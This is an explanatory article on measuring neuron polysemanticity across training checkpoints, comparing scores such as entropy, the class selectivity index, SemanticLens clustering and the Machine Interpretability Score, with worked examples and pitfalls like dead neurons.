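# Measuring neuron polysemanticity over the course of training

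## Neurons, features and training checkpoints

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers that turn an input (such as a photograph or a passage of text) into an output (such as a label or a guess at the next word). Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs are good. As a result, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains, the arithmetic inside the network is simple and fully known but does not explain the network's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this behaviour by working out what the network's internal parts do.

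Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which has long been an obstacle to interpreting neural networks. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and they call neurons that respond to only one thing monosemantic. Polysemanticity is a matter of degree, so researchers have built scores to measure it. Some researchers compute these scores at successive training checkpoints, average them over all the neurons, and interpret a falling average as a sign that the network's concepts are becoming more separate.

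### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes a list of numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the formula for neuron $j$ as

$$\text{activation}_j(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j)$$

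where $\mathbf{x}$ is the incoming list, $\mathbf{w}_j$ the neuron's weights, $b_j$ its bias and $\sigma$ the nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice of $\sigma$, called ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero, so the neuron stays silent unless the input matches its weights well enough. A second set of weights carries the activation onward to later layers.

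In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the neurons are the hidden units of the MLP blocks, and each has one activation per token (a word or a piece of one). A convolutional image network applies the same weights across the image, producing a grid of activations called a channel. Researchers usually treat the channel as one neuron and use the grid's average, or sometimes its maximum, as the activation.

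ResNet-50, an image classifier, has 2,048 neurons in the layer just before its output. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) collected the 100 test images that most strongly activated each of these neurons and cropped each image to the part responsible. The crops for neuron 1929 formed two groups, one of lipstick and one of boars. Other neurons responded much more consistently, such as neuron 712 to coral textures and neuron 1498 to lines. A few hundred of the 2,048 neurons stood out as more polysemantic than the rest.

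Lipstick and boar are features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. It is hard to define features more strictly, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered a few definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too loose, because "cat plus car" would then qualify as readily as "cat". Restricting features to concepts that people understand is too narrow, because a network might represent a chemical property that chemists haven't discovered yet. They leaned towards calling something a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it, though they admit this definition is slightly circular.

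In a synthetic task this matters little, because the experimenter generates the data from a known list of features. In a real network the researcher has to infer the features from whatever excites the neurons, and may infer them wrongly. The top images for neuron 271 in ResNet-50 include toy windmills and dogs. An image-comparison model separates the two groups, but Dreyer and colleagues think the neuron is probably detecting triangles, which appear in both the windmills and the dogs' ears. Whether a neuron's meanings count as unrelated also depends partly on how researchers describe the images. Dreyer and colleagues describe neuron 1506 as responding to white spots, on dark round objects or on bird wings, and treat these meanings as fairly related. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe the same neuron as firing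 for clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds, and use it as an example of polysemanticity.

### Polysemanticity, superposition and disentanglement

A neuron is polysemantic if several unrelated features raise its activation. Polysemanticity can be observed without knowing its cause.

Superposition, one proposed cause of polysemanticity, concerns a whole layer. Elhage and colleagues assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's activations. If feature $i$ has direction $\mathbf{W}_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the layer's activation vector is the sum $x_1\mathbf{W}_1 + x_2\mathbf{W}_2 + \dots$. A layer of $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$, so a layer can represent far more features than it has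 neurons. These features interfere with one another, since the presence of one looks like the faint presence of several others. The interference is low when features are sparse (each one absent from most inputs), because few are present at once.

"Toy Models of Superposition" includes a small demonstration in which a network must represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense features, the trained network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

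If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic when there are no more features than neurons, which is why the third idea needs its own name. For example, in a layer of two neurons, ignoring the nonlinear function, lipstick might push the activations along (1, 1) and boar along (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. The two directions are at right angles, though, so the features can be separated exactly. Adding the two activations gives twice the amount of lipstick, and subtracting the second from the first gives twice the amount of boar.

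Feature disentanglement is the degree to which an observer can read different features from a layer without one disturbing another. The lipstick-and-boar layer has perfect disentanglement, but its features do not align with single neurons. There is some reason to expect alignment in real networks, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neurons' axes special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and say that it encourages alignment but does not guarantee it. People usually hope that a score computed neuron by neuron indicates disentanglement, but such a score is sensitive to alignment.

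Researchers now dispute how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from superposition. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image classifier, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cases like it helped persuade much of the field that networks combine unrelated concepts to save space. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Cammarata says he was persuaded too but now thinks the evidence was misread. The standard example was InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He attributes this to flaws in its architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. He reports that with later architectural improvements, and no change in model size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. If he is right, polysemanticity can vary a great deal for reasons that have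 little to do with how many features a network must represent.

### Steps, epochs and checkpoints

At each training step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Image networks usually train for many epochs, so papers about them tend to report progress in epochs. Large language models train on most of their text only once or a few times, and papers about them report progress in steps or tokens.

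The number of tokens per training step varies between runs. A step covers 4.19 million tokens in the run studied in *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) and about one million in the models trained in *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025).

A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at one moment of training. Some developers publish theirs. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), saves one at least every 1,000 steps and has released 267 for a single model in its OLMo series. Anyone can load two of these, run the same inputs through both, and compare the neurons. Whatever happened in between stays out of sight, so the spacing matters. For Pythia, a family of open language models built for research, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026)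 uses checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and onward by doubling to 512, then at 1,000, 3,000 and every 10,000 steps from 13,000 to 143,000. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, worked with three, at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps. A score that shot up and fell back within the first thousand steps would be plain in the Pythia series and invisible in the GPT-2 one. (Step 0 is useful for another reason. The weights there are still random, so whatever score the neurons get owes nothing to learning.)

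Within one run, a neuron keeps its number. Neuron 1929 is a particular row in a table of weights, and training changes the values in the row without moving the row. It therefore makes sense to subtract the neuron's score at one checkpoint from its score at the next. Between runs the number carries no information. The hidden layer passes on the sum

$$\sum_{j} \mathbf{v}_j\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j)$$

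where $\mathbf{v}_j$ holds the outgoing weights of neuron $j$, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swapping two neurons together with all their weights gives a different table and exactly the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call this a permutation symmetry. Nothing pushes two runs with different random starting weights towards the same ordering.

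A better matching method would not help for most neurons either. Gurnee and colleagues studied GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds, comparing every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four on 100 million tokens. Depending on the model, only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in another model. In the medium-sized version, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons did.

A neuron that keeps the same row can also change what it responds to. Wilam followed a 1.5-billion-parameter code model through 35 checkpoints and identified the 5% of neurons that responded most to each of 169 elements of the Python language. For the 16 elements whose grammar dictates a following token, the model's loss at those positions reached its floor within the first 4% of training. The sets of neurons never stabilized for any of the 169 elements. For the elements where he could make the comparison, only 14%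 of the neurons in a set at the 4% mark were still in it at the end of training. However, 57% of departures from a set were followed by a later return.

Wilam's result is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding by Nandan and colleagues that more than 80% of their "universal" neurons were still universal at a later checkpoint. Universal neurons were only about 5% of the total, and the test was whether a neuron still had a close counterpart in another run, which it could pass with a new counterpart and a new role. Wilam's result is the more important warning for anyone tracking scores, because he examined the responses themselves.

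One could also track features, which may lie along directions that cut across the neurons. The usual tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained on the activations of the model under study. It takes a layer's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a much longer list, $\mathbf{z} = g(E(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{c}) + \mathbf{d})$, where $g$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Training sets the matrix $E$ and the offsets $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{d}$, and allows only a few entries of $\mathbf{z}$ to be active at once. The autoencoder then rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from those few entries as accurately as it can. Solinsky and Pakhomov used a list 32 times as long as the original vector. The entries tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, but they have no fixed numbering. Takahashi and colleagues point out that autoencoders trained from different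 random seeds find different features even in the same model, which makes comparison across checkpoints harder. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate autoencoder for every layer and checkpoint it examines and then has to match the features across them, a step that isn't needed when tracking neurons.

### Why the average matters, and what could move it

Researchers would like neurons to be monosemantic because such neurons are easy to inspect. They can look at what activates a neuron, name it, and follow its outgoing weights to see what it influences. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where about 200 neurons were enough to account almost completely for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. A neuron like number 1929 makes such a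 chain harder to interpret, because researchers have to work out each time whether it is responding to lipstick or to a boar.

Polysemanticity may be a smaller problem than people assumed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a language model's output, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons promotes the word "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the writer of the fourth Gospel. That neuron looks polysemantic if judged by the inputs that activate it, but it promotes the same word in both cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, are similarly optimistic, and describe neurons as sparse, predictable units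 that people can describe concisely. But a model can still need a very large number of interpretable neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to preserve its predictions, and found that the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

These are reasons to track polysemanticity during training, and perhaps to steer it. The usual summary is an aggregate score, most simply the mean $S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j s_j(t)$, where $s_j(t)$ is the score of neuron $j$ at checkpoint $t$ and $N$ is the number of neurons. The mean does not depend on the order of the neurons, so it can be compared between runs even where individual neurons have no counterparts. But a change in the mean between two checkpoints leaves open what changed in the network.

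If the score counts the features each neuron responds to, and its mean over ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons falls from 2.0 to 1.8, there are about 410 fewer pairings of a neuron with a feature. Several changes could each produce this drop. Perhaps 410 neurons each lost one of their two features while other neurons went on representing those features, which is the result someone hoping for disentanglement would want. Perhaps 205 two-feature neurons went dead, meaning that their output no longer varies between inputs, and now score zero. The network might have stopped representing some features altogether. Or it might have kept every feature and rotated their directions towards the neurons' axes, which would leave the interference between features unchanged.

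## How a neuron is scored and followed over training

Researchers score neurons in different ways. Some start from a list of features or classes and measure how strongly the neuron responds to each. Others collect the inputs that excite the neuron most and measure how much those inputs have in common. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) treat the two approaches as complementary and use both, but they concede that all their scores are proxies for something hard to measure.

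A neuron can look monosemantic by one approach and polysemantic by the other. If the hundred images that activate it most strongly all show lipsticks, it counts as monosemantic under the second approach, even if it also responds to boars at half strength.

### Sensitivity to known features

In a synthetic task, the experimenter can measure a neuron's response to each feature directly. In the bachelor's thesis *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, Plettscher trains networks on synthetic data and measures how sensitive each neuron is to each feature. The sensitivity $g_i$ is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as feature $i$ grows stronger. Plettscher takes the absolute value, so a feature that suppresses the neuron counts as much as one that excites it.

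Each neuron now has a list of sensitivities, and there are several ways to boil the list down to one number. The simplest is to choose a threshold $\theta$ and count the features above it:

$$\#\{i : |g_i| > \theta\}$$

Plettscher objects that this count relies on a hand-chosen threshold and treats a sensitivity barely above it the same as a very large one. The count also depends on the overall size of the weights, which makes it awkward to follow through training. If training doubles a neuron's incoming weights and bias, all its sensitivities double, and more of them exceed a fixed threshold even though the pattern of responses is the same.

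Entropy avoids both problems. Divide each sensitivity by the total, so that the results $p_i = |g_i| / \sum_j |g_j|$ add up to one, and compute

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

$H$ is low when a few features account for most of the neuron's sensitivity and high when the sensitivity is spread across many. $e^H$ can be read as a number of features, because it equals $k$ for a neuron that is equally sensitive to $k$ features and insensitive to the rest. Plettscher objects that a neuron representing no features has the same entropy as a neuron representing one.

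Plettscher settles on a third score, the sum of the sensitivities divided by the largest:

$$P(n) = \frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\max_i |g_i|}$$

$P$ also equals $k$ for a neuron with $k$ equal sensitivities. It needs no threshold, and Plettscher sets it to 0 for a neuron that is sensitive to nothing. A monosemanticity ratio by Jermyn and colleagues, which is roughly the reciprocal of $P$, inspired the measure. Their ratio uses the neuron's activations instead of its sensitivities and leaves negative values out of the sum, so it ignores features that suppress the neuron.

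In a linear network, $g_i$ is the same for every input, but in a network with ReLU neurons it depends on which other features are present. Plettscher therefore uses integrated gradients to get a representative value. This method starts from an input with no features, raises feature $i$ from 0 to 1 in 50 steps while every other feature stays at 0, and averages the rate of change over the steps. Because feature $i$ rises by 1 in total, the average rate equals the total change. The sensitivity is therefore, up to a small numerical error, the amount by which the neuron's activation changes when feature $i$ appears alone.

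Suppose a neuron adds two features, subtracts 1.5, and passes the result through a ReLU. It fires only when both features are present at close to full strength. Neither feature activates it alone, so both sensitivities are zero and the neuron scores 0, the same as a dead neuron.

The average of $P$ also leaves out how many features the network represents in total. Plettscher points out that an average of two features per neuron means something different in a network that represents 3 features than in one that represents 100. The thesis therefore reports a second measure, which divides one unit of representation per neuron among the features in proportion to the neuron's sensitivities. Plettscher adds up each feature's shares from all the neurons, caps the sum at 1, and averages over the features. The measure is 1 when five neurons each represent a different one of five features, and 0.5 when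 three neurons each represent two of six features. In principle, this would show when a network's average $P$ fell because the network had stopped representing some features. But each neuron's full unit is divided among the features however weakly the neuron responds, so in a network with many more neurons than features the measure is near 1 almost regardless of what the network has learned.

### The class selectivity index

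Photographs don't come with a list of features, but they often come with class labels. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) adapted an index from neuroscience, where researchers had long used similar ones to describe the selectivity of cells in the brain. The experimenter runs a test set through the network and averages the neuron's activation over the images of each class. If $m_{\max}$ is the highest class average and $m_{\text{rest}}$ the mean response to all the other classes, the class selectivity index is

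$$SI = \frac{m_{\max} - m_{\text{rest}}}{m_{\max} + m_{\text{rest}}}$$

A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a neuron that responds to one class alone scores 1. A higher index therefore indicates lower polysemanticity. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds a tiny constant to the denominator so that a dead neuron scores 0 instead of producing a division by zero.

The index measures how strongly a neuron's response is concentrated on one class, and classes are a poor stand-in for features. A neuron that detects the colour red responds to both fire engines and strawberries, so it gets a low score even though it detects only one feature. A neuron that responds to wheels and windscreens gets a high score if both occur mainly in pictures of cars. A related problem, noted in the 2018 paper, is that a neuron with a little information about every class will have a low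 index. The experiments in that paper therefore also used mutual information, which should pick out neurons informative about several classes, and the results were similar.

There is another limitation, which becomes visible when the index is written in terms of $P$. Let $C$ be the number of classes, and let $P$ now be the sum of the class averages divided by the largest. If no class average is negative, a little algebra gives

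$$SI = \frac{C - P}{C + P - 2}$$

ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, usually has 1,000 classes. A neuron that responds equally to two of them and to nothing else has $P = 2$ and an index of 0.998, while a neuron that responds to just one scores 1. The index therefore barely distinguishes a lipstick neuron from a lipstick-and-boar neuron, though the word "polysemantic" was coined for that difference. For the index to fall to 0.5, a neuron's class averages would have to add up to 334 times the largest. So on a dataset with many classes, a change in the average index mostly reflects how much neurons respond to the classes as a whole, and depends little on whether they respond strongly to one class or two.

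The formula also assumes that activations can't be negative, which is true of ReLU but false of GELU, a smoother function common in transformers. With $m_{\max} = 0.1$ and $m_{\text{rest}} = -0.05$, the index would be 3. *Feature contamination* (2024) uses absolute values in the denominator and compares the favourite class with the mean over all classes, including the favourite. This keeps the score in range, but any neuron with a positive average for its favourite class and a negative overall mean scores practically 1, whether the gap between the two is large or small.

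*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) combines class labels with the approach that starts from the neuron. It takes the images that activate the neuron most, weights each image's label by how strongly the image activates the neuron, and finds the smallest number of classes that account for a preset share of the activation. If one class is enough, the neuron gets the maximum score of 1. This score can distinguish a neuron that responds most strongly to one class from a neuron that responds most strongly to two, but it doesn't measure weaker responses.

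### One neuron, several scores

Suppose there are four features and a neuron responds to them with strengths 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The table gives its scores, along with those of three simpler neurons. For the class selectivity index, the four features stand in for four classes.

| Score | This neuron | One feature only | Four features equally | Dead neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count above 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
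| Exponentiated entropy, $e^H$ | 3.4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| $P$ | 2.0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The responses add up to 2.0 and the largest is 1.0, so $P = 2.0$. Dividing by the total gives shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, whose entropy is 1.22, and $e^{1.22}$ is about 3.4. Three responses exceed 0.3. The mean of the three weaker responses is 0.33, so the index is $(1 - 0.33)/(1 + 0.33) = 0.5$.

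The three feature counts agree for the simple living neurons but differ for this one because they weight weak responses differently. The threshold count includes each 0.4 as a full feature and leaves out the 0.2. $P$ counts each response as a fraction of the strongest, so the three weak ones together add one feature. Entropy gives weak responses more weight than $P$ does. For every neuron, $e^H$ is at least $P$, because $H$ is a weighted average of the values $\ln(1/p_i)$, and the smallest of these, which belongs to the strongest response, equals $\ln P$.

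$P$ can also give the same score to very different neurons. A neuron with one response of 1.0 and ten of 0.1 has $P = 2.0$, as does a neuron with two equal responses. For the first neuron, $e^H$ is 6.3 and the count of responses above 0.3 is 1. It's hard to say which of these numbers is right, because that depends on whether the weak responses matter to the rest of the network, which none of the scores measures.

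The measures can also move in opposite directions between checkpoints. Suppose the responses at the next checkpoint are 1.0, 0.9, 0.25 and 0.25. $P$ has risen from 2.0 to 2.4, because the second feature's response is now nearly as large as the first's. The number of responses above 0.3 has fallen from 3 to 2, and exponentiated entropy has fallen only slightly, from 3.39 to 3.33. Whether the neuron has become more or less polysemantic therefore depends on the measure used.

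All these scores reduce the response to each feature to a single number, usually an average. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, argue that averages hide too much. In the language model they study, some neurons respond to news stories about sport and about business at clearly different levels, while others respond to both across the same range. They compare the full distributions of activations. If $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are the distributions for $k$ concepts and $M$ is their average, the score is

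$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{H}(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \mathcal{H}(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy in bits. This is a normalised Jensen–Shannon distance. It is 0 when the neuron's activation is distributed identically for every concept and 1 when the distributions don't overlap at all. Fereidouni and colleagues read a high value as a sign of monosemanticity.

That reading is questionable because the score measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the concept, which can be high even if the neuron responds to every concept. If the example neuron's responses to each feature hardly vary from one input to the next, an activation of 1.0 or 0.2 identifies the feature and an activation of 0.4 narrows it down to two, so the neuron scores 0.87. A neuron that responds steadily to one feature and stays at the same low level for the other three scores only 0.64, though it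 is more monosemantic by any ordinary standard. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a score of 1 to a neuron whose activations all belong to one concept. This corrects the score for neurons that are otherwise completely silent, but not for neurons that hover around a resting level.

### The spread of a neuron's strongest examples

When there is neither a list of features nor a set of labels, researchers fall back on the top-activating examples. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, turn the sort of gallery that revealed the lipstick-and-boar neuron into a number. For each neuron they

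1. find the images in the probe dataset that activate it most (between 20 and 50, depending on the experiment);
2. crop each image to the part responsible, using a method that traces the activation back to the pixels;
3. pass the crops through a separate image model, by default one called DINOv2, which turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for images with similar content;
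4. compare the embeddings.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The clarity of a neuron is the average similarity over all pairs of its $n$ examples:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j)$$

For polysemanticity, a standard clustering algorithm divides the examples into two clusters, $A$ and $B$. Dreyer and colleagues add up the embeddings within each cluster and compare the two sums:

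$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos\Big(\sum_{i \in A} \mathbf{v}_i,\ \sum_{i \in B} \mathbf{v}_i\Big)$$

The algorithm always sorts a neuron's crops into two clusters. If all the crops show coral, both clusters contain coral and the score is close to zero. If the crops show five unrelated things, there are still only two clusters. The score therefore measures how different the two clusters are, not the number of features.

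The polysemanticity score also behaves differently from clarity when one feature is rare. For example, if any two lipstick crops have a similarity of 1, any two boar crops also have 1, and a lipstick and a boar have 0.2, then a neuron with 25 crops of each has a clarity of 0.59. With 48 lipsticks and 2 boars, clarity rises to 0.94, which makes the neuron look nearly monosemantic. The polysemanticity score is 0.8 in both cases, provided the algorithm puts the boars in their own cluster, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on how many embeddings went into each sum.

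To check the scores against human judgement, Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the polysemanticity study, participants looked at a neuron's top 20 crops and said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or no common theme. One theme counted as 0, two or more as 1, and no common theme as 0.5. Half of the questions were controls, which showed crops either from a single clear neuron or from two clear neurons mixed together. Excluding participants who got fewer than 72% of the controls right left 85 of 108 sets of answers. Across the user studies, the correlations between computed scores and human answers were above 0.74. The two-cluster score did better than both clarity alone and an earlier proposal that measured how much clarity improves when the examples are split into clusters.

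This is decent evidence that the score matches what people see in a gallery. It is a bit weaker than the correlation suggests, because the researchers picked the control neurons by their clarity scores, so people whose judgments of clarity differed from the embedding model's scores were more likely to drop out. Also, people who see 20 crops can't know what the neuron does on the thousands of inputs that activate it less.

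Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, does without a separate embedding model. He keeps the neuron's weighted inputs as a list instead of adding them up:

$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{h} \odot \mathbf{w}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the neuron's input, $\mathbf{w}$ is its incoming weights, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Two inputs can produce the same activation for different reasons, and the list of products $\mathbf{h} \odot \mathbf{w}$ shows the difference. With weights (1, 1), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give a total of 1, but their lists are at right angles.

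Foote applied this to the language model GPT2-small, using 10,000 texts. For each neuron he collected up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of its maximum activation. He took the first 100 above that threshold rather than the top 100, to include behaviour somewhat below the peak. The distance between two examples is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists, and an algorithm merges examples into clusters until the clusters are more than 0.5 apart. The number of clusters, or the mean or maximum distance between examples, can then serve as a polysemanticity score. One neuron in the seventh layer gave six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events, so a cluster count can overstate how many unrelated things a neuron responds to. In another neuron, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered those of a secondary one by almost 50 to 1, so someone reading a dozen examples would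 have called it monosemantic.

Foote reports no user study, but shows that the clusters are tighter and better separated with the weights than without them. The median distance within clusters falls from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between them rises from 0.63 to 0.73. Bağcı and colleagues compute essentially the same list of products for image models, and use a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters automatically. *NeuronScope* (2026) clusters segments of text instead, and finds three distinct activation patterns in a single language-model neuron. Clustering algorithms readily find clusters in noise, so *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) adds a null baseline.

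Each choice of embedding has a drawback for tracking a network through training. Foote's lists come from the network's own computation, so they don't depend on an outside measure of which images are alike. But the network changes at every step, and a distance of 0.5 may not mean the same thing at step 1,000 as at step 100,000. An external model stays the same, but its similarity measure may be wrong for the features the network uses, as with the neuron that seemed to combine toy windmills and dogs but was probably detecting triangles.

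### The Machine Interpretability Score

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) starts from a test given to people. A participant sees two sets of images, one that excites a neuron strongly and one that excites it weakly. The participant then sees two new images, one of each kind, and has to say which belongs with the strong set. If people usually get this right, they have understood something about the neuron. The test is expensive. An earlier study that used it cost at least 12,000 dollars and covered 767 neurons in nine networks.

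The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) gives the same test to a program. DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how alike two images are, compares each new image with every image in both sets. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity of image $q$ to the set $E$, with $E^+$ for the strong set, $E^-$ for the weak one, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ for the new images. The program computes how much closer each new image is to the strong set than to the weak one:

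$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)$$

The probability of a correct answer is then

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The MIS is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks. A neuron whose strong and weak images are indistinguishable to DreamSim scores 0.5, and a perfectly predictable one approaches 1.

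The constant $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is, and Zimmermann and colleagues tuned it on 5% of the neurons with human scores, arriving at 0.16. (The paper prints $\alpha$ as a multiplier, but that can't be how they used it. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, so $\Delta_+ - \Delta_-$ is at most 4, and multiplying by 0.16 would cap the score at about 0.65. They report scores as high as 0.99. Presumably the program divides by 0.16.)

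The MIS has been validated more thoroughly than any other score described here. On the neurons with human scores, each based on about 30 people's answers, it correlated with human performance at 0.80. Because 30 answers give only a rough estimate of how interpretable a neuron is, even a perfect score would have reached only about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the MIS to predict how well people would do on untested neurons. In each of two networks, they chose the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the neurons with the highest scores and worst on those with the lowest, with randomly chosen neurons in between.

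The MIS measures interpretability, and polysemanticity is only one of the things that can lower it. A neuron that responds to both lipsticks and boars would probably lose points, since a picture of a lipstick resembles only some of the images that activate the neuron strongly. It could still score well if the images that activate it weakly were all empty landscapes. A neuron with one abstract feature, such as symmetry, might score badly because its strongly activating images don't look much alike. A falling average MIS could therefore mean that neurons are taking on more features, or that they are replacing simple features with complicated ones. For both the MIS and the SemanticLens scores, people judged neurons from finished networks, so the human evidence doesn't directly cover half-trained networks, whose neurons may respond to things that neurons in finished networks don't.

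### Following the scores from checkpoint to checkpoint

Once there is a score, tracking it is mostly a matter of keeping everything except the network the same.

1. Choose a probe dataset and use it for every checkpoint, with the same image sizes and crops or the same lengths of text.
2. If the score relies on an external embedding, choose one model and one version of it for the whole series.
3. Load a checkpoint, run every probe input through it, and record each neuron's activation on each input.
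4. Mark the dead neurons.
5. If the score uses top-activating examples, select them again from this checkpoint's activations.
6. Compute each living neuron's score, and save it with the neuron's number, the checkpoint and the list of examples.
7. After the last checkpoint, compute the averages.

A neuron's class selectivity should be scored on enough images of each class, but scores computed during training don't always meet this condition. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) computed the class selectivity index on each batch during training, because it used the index to steer the network. A single batch may hold only a few images of a class, or none. For its analysis, the paper recomputed the index on the whole test set. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) computes the index for each neuron in the main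 layers of a ResNet-50 at every epoch.

A fixed embedding model also saves a lot of computation. Zimmermann and colleagues compute DreamSim's features for each image once, store them, and then compare images by looking up the stored features. Scoring a whole network takes less than an hour on average on one GPU. Since the images don't change between checkpoints, the same features can be used for all of them, and the team scored a ResNet-50 after each of 100 epochs. This reuse doesn't work for SemanticLens crops, because the part of an image that excites a neuron depends on the network's weights, so the crops and their embeddings can change at every checkpoint.

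Selecting the examples again at each checkpoint is essential because, with whole images and an external embedding, a gallery taken from the finished network would give exactly the same clarity and polysemanticity at every checkpoint, however much the network had changed. Even with reselection, a neuron may switch from one feature to another without any effect on its score. A neuron that goes from lipsticks to coral, for example, is monosemantic both before and after. Such switches are likely to be common, since Wilam found that the neurons most responsive to particular elements of Python kept changing throughout training. Researchers need the saved lists of examples to notice them.

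Dead neurons need an explicit rule because they can distort the averages. A dead neuron has $P = 0$ and a class selectivity index of 0. As neurons die during training, the average $P$ would therefore make the network look more monosemantic, while the average selectivity index would make it look less selective. Zimmermann and colleagues exclude a neuron if its highest and lowest activations over the entire ImageNet training set differ by less than $10^{-8}$. Of the 835 finished networks they examined, 256 had no such neurons, but in 22 networks the proportion was above 5%. In their training experiments, Dreyer and colleagues drop neurons that never contribute more than 0.5% to any of the network's decisions on the test set. This rule also removes neurons that are active but that the network ignores.

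Excluding dead neurons can change the result. If the average over ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons falls from 2.0 to 1.8 only because 205 two-feature neurons have died and now score 0, the remaining neurons still average 2.0. But excluding dead neurons also changes which neurons are averaged. If those that died had unusually high scores, the average falls even though no remaining neuron has changed. It is safest to report the number of dead neurons separately and to compare two checkpoints using only the neurons alive at both.

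A network's average selectivity index also depends on how the average is taken. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* takes the mean within each layer and then the mean across layers, so a neuron in a narrow layer has more influence than one in a wide layer. If 100 neurons in one layer have an index of 0.2 and 1,000 in the next have 0.6, the average over layers is 0.4 and the average over neurons is 0.56. Both averages are valid, but a change confined to the wide layer will look much smaller in the average over layers.

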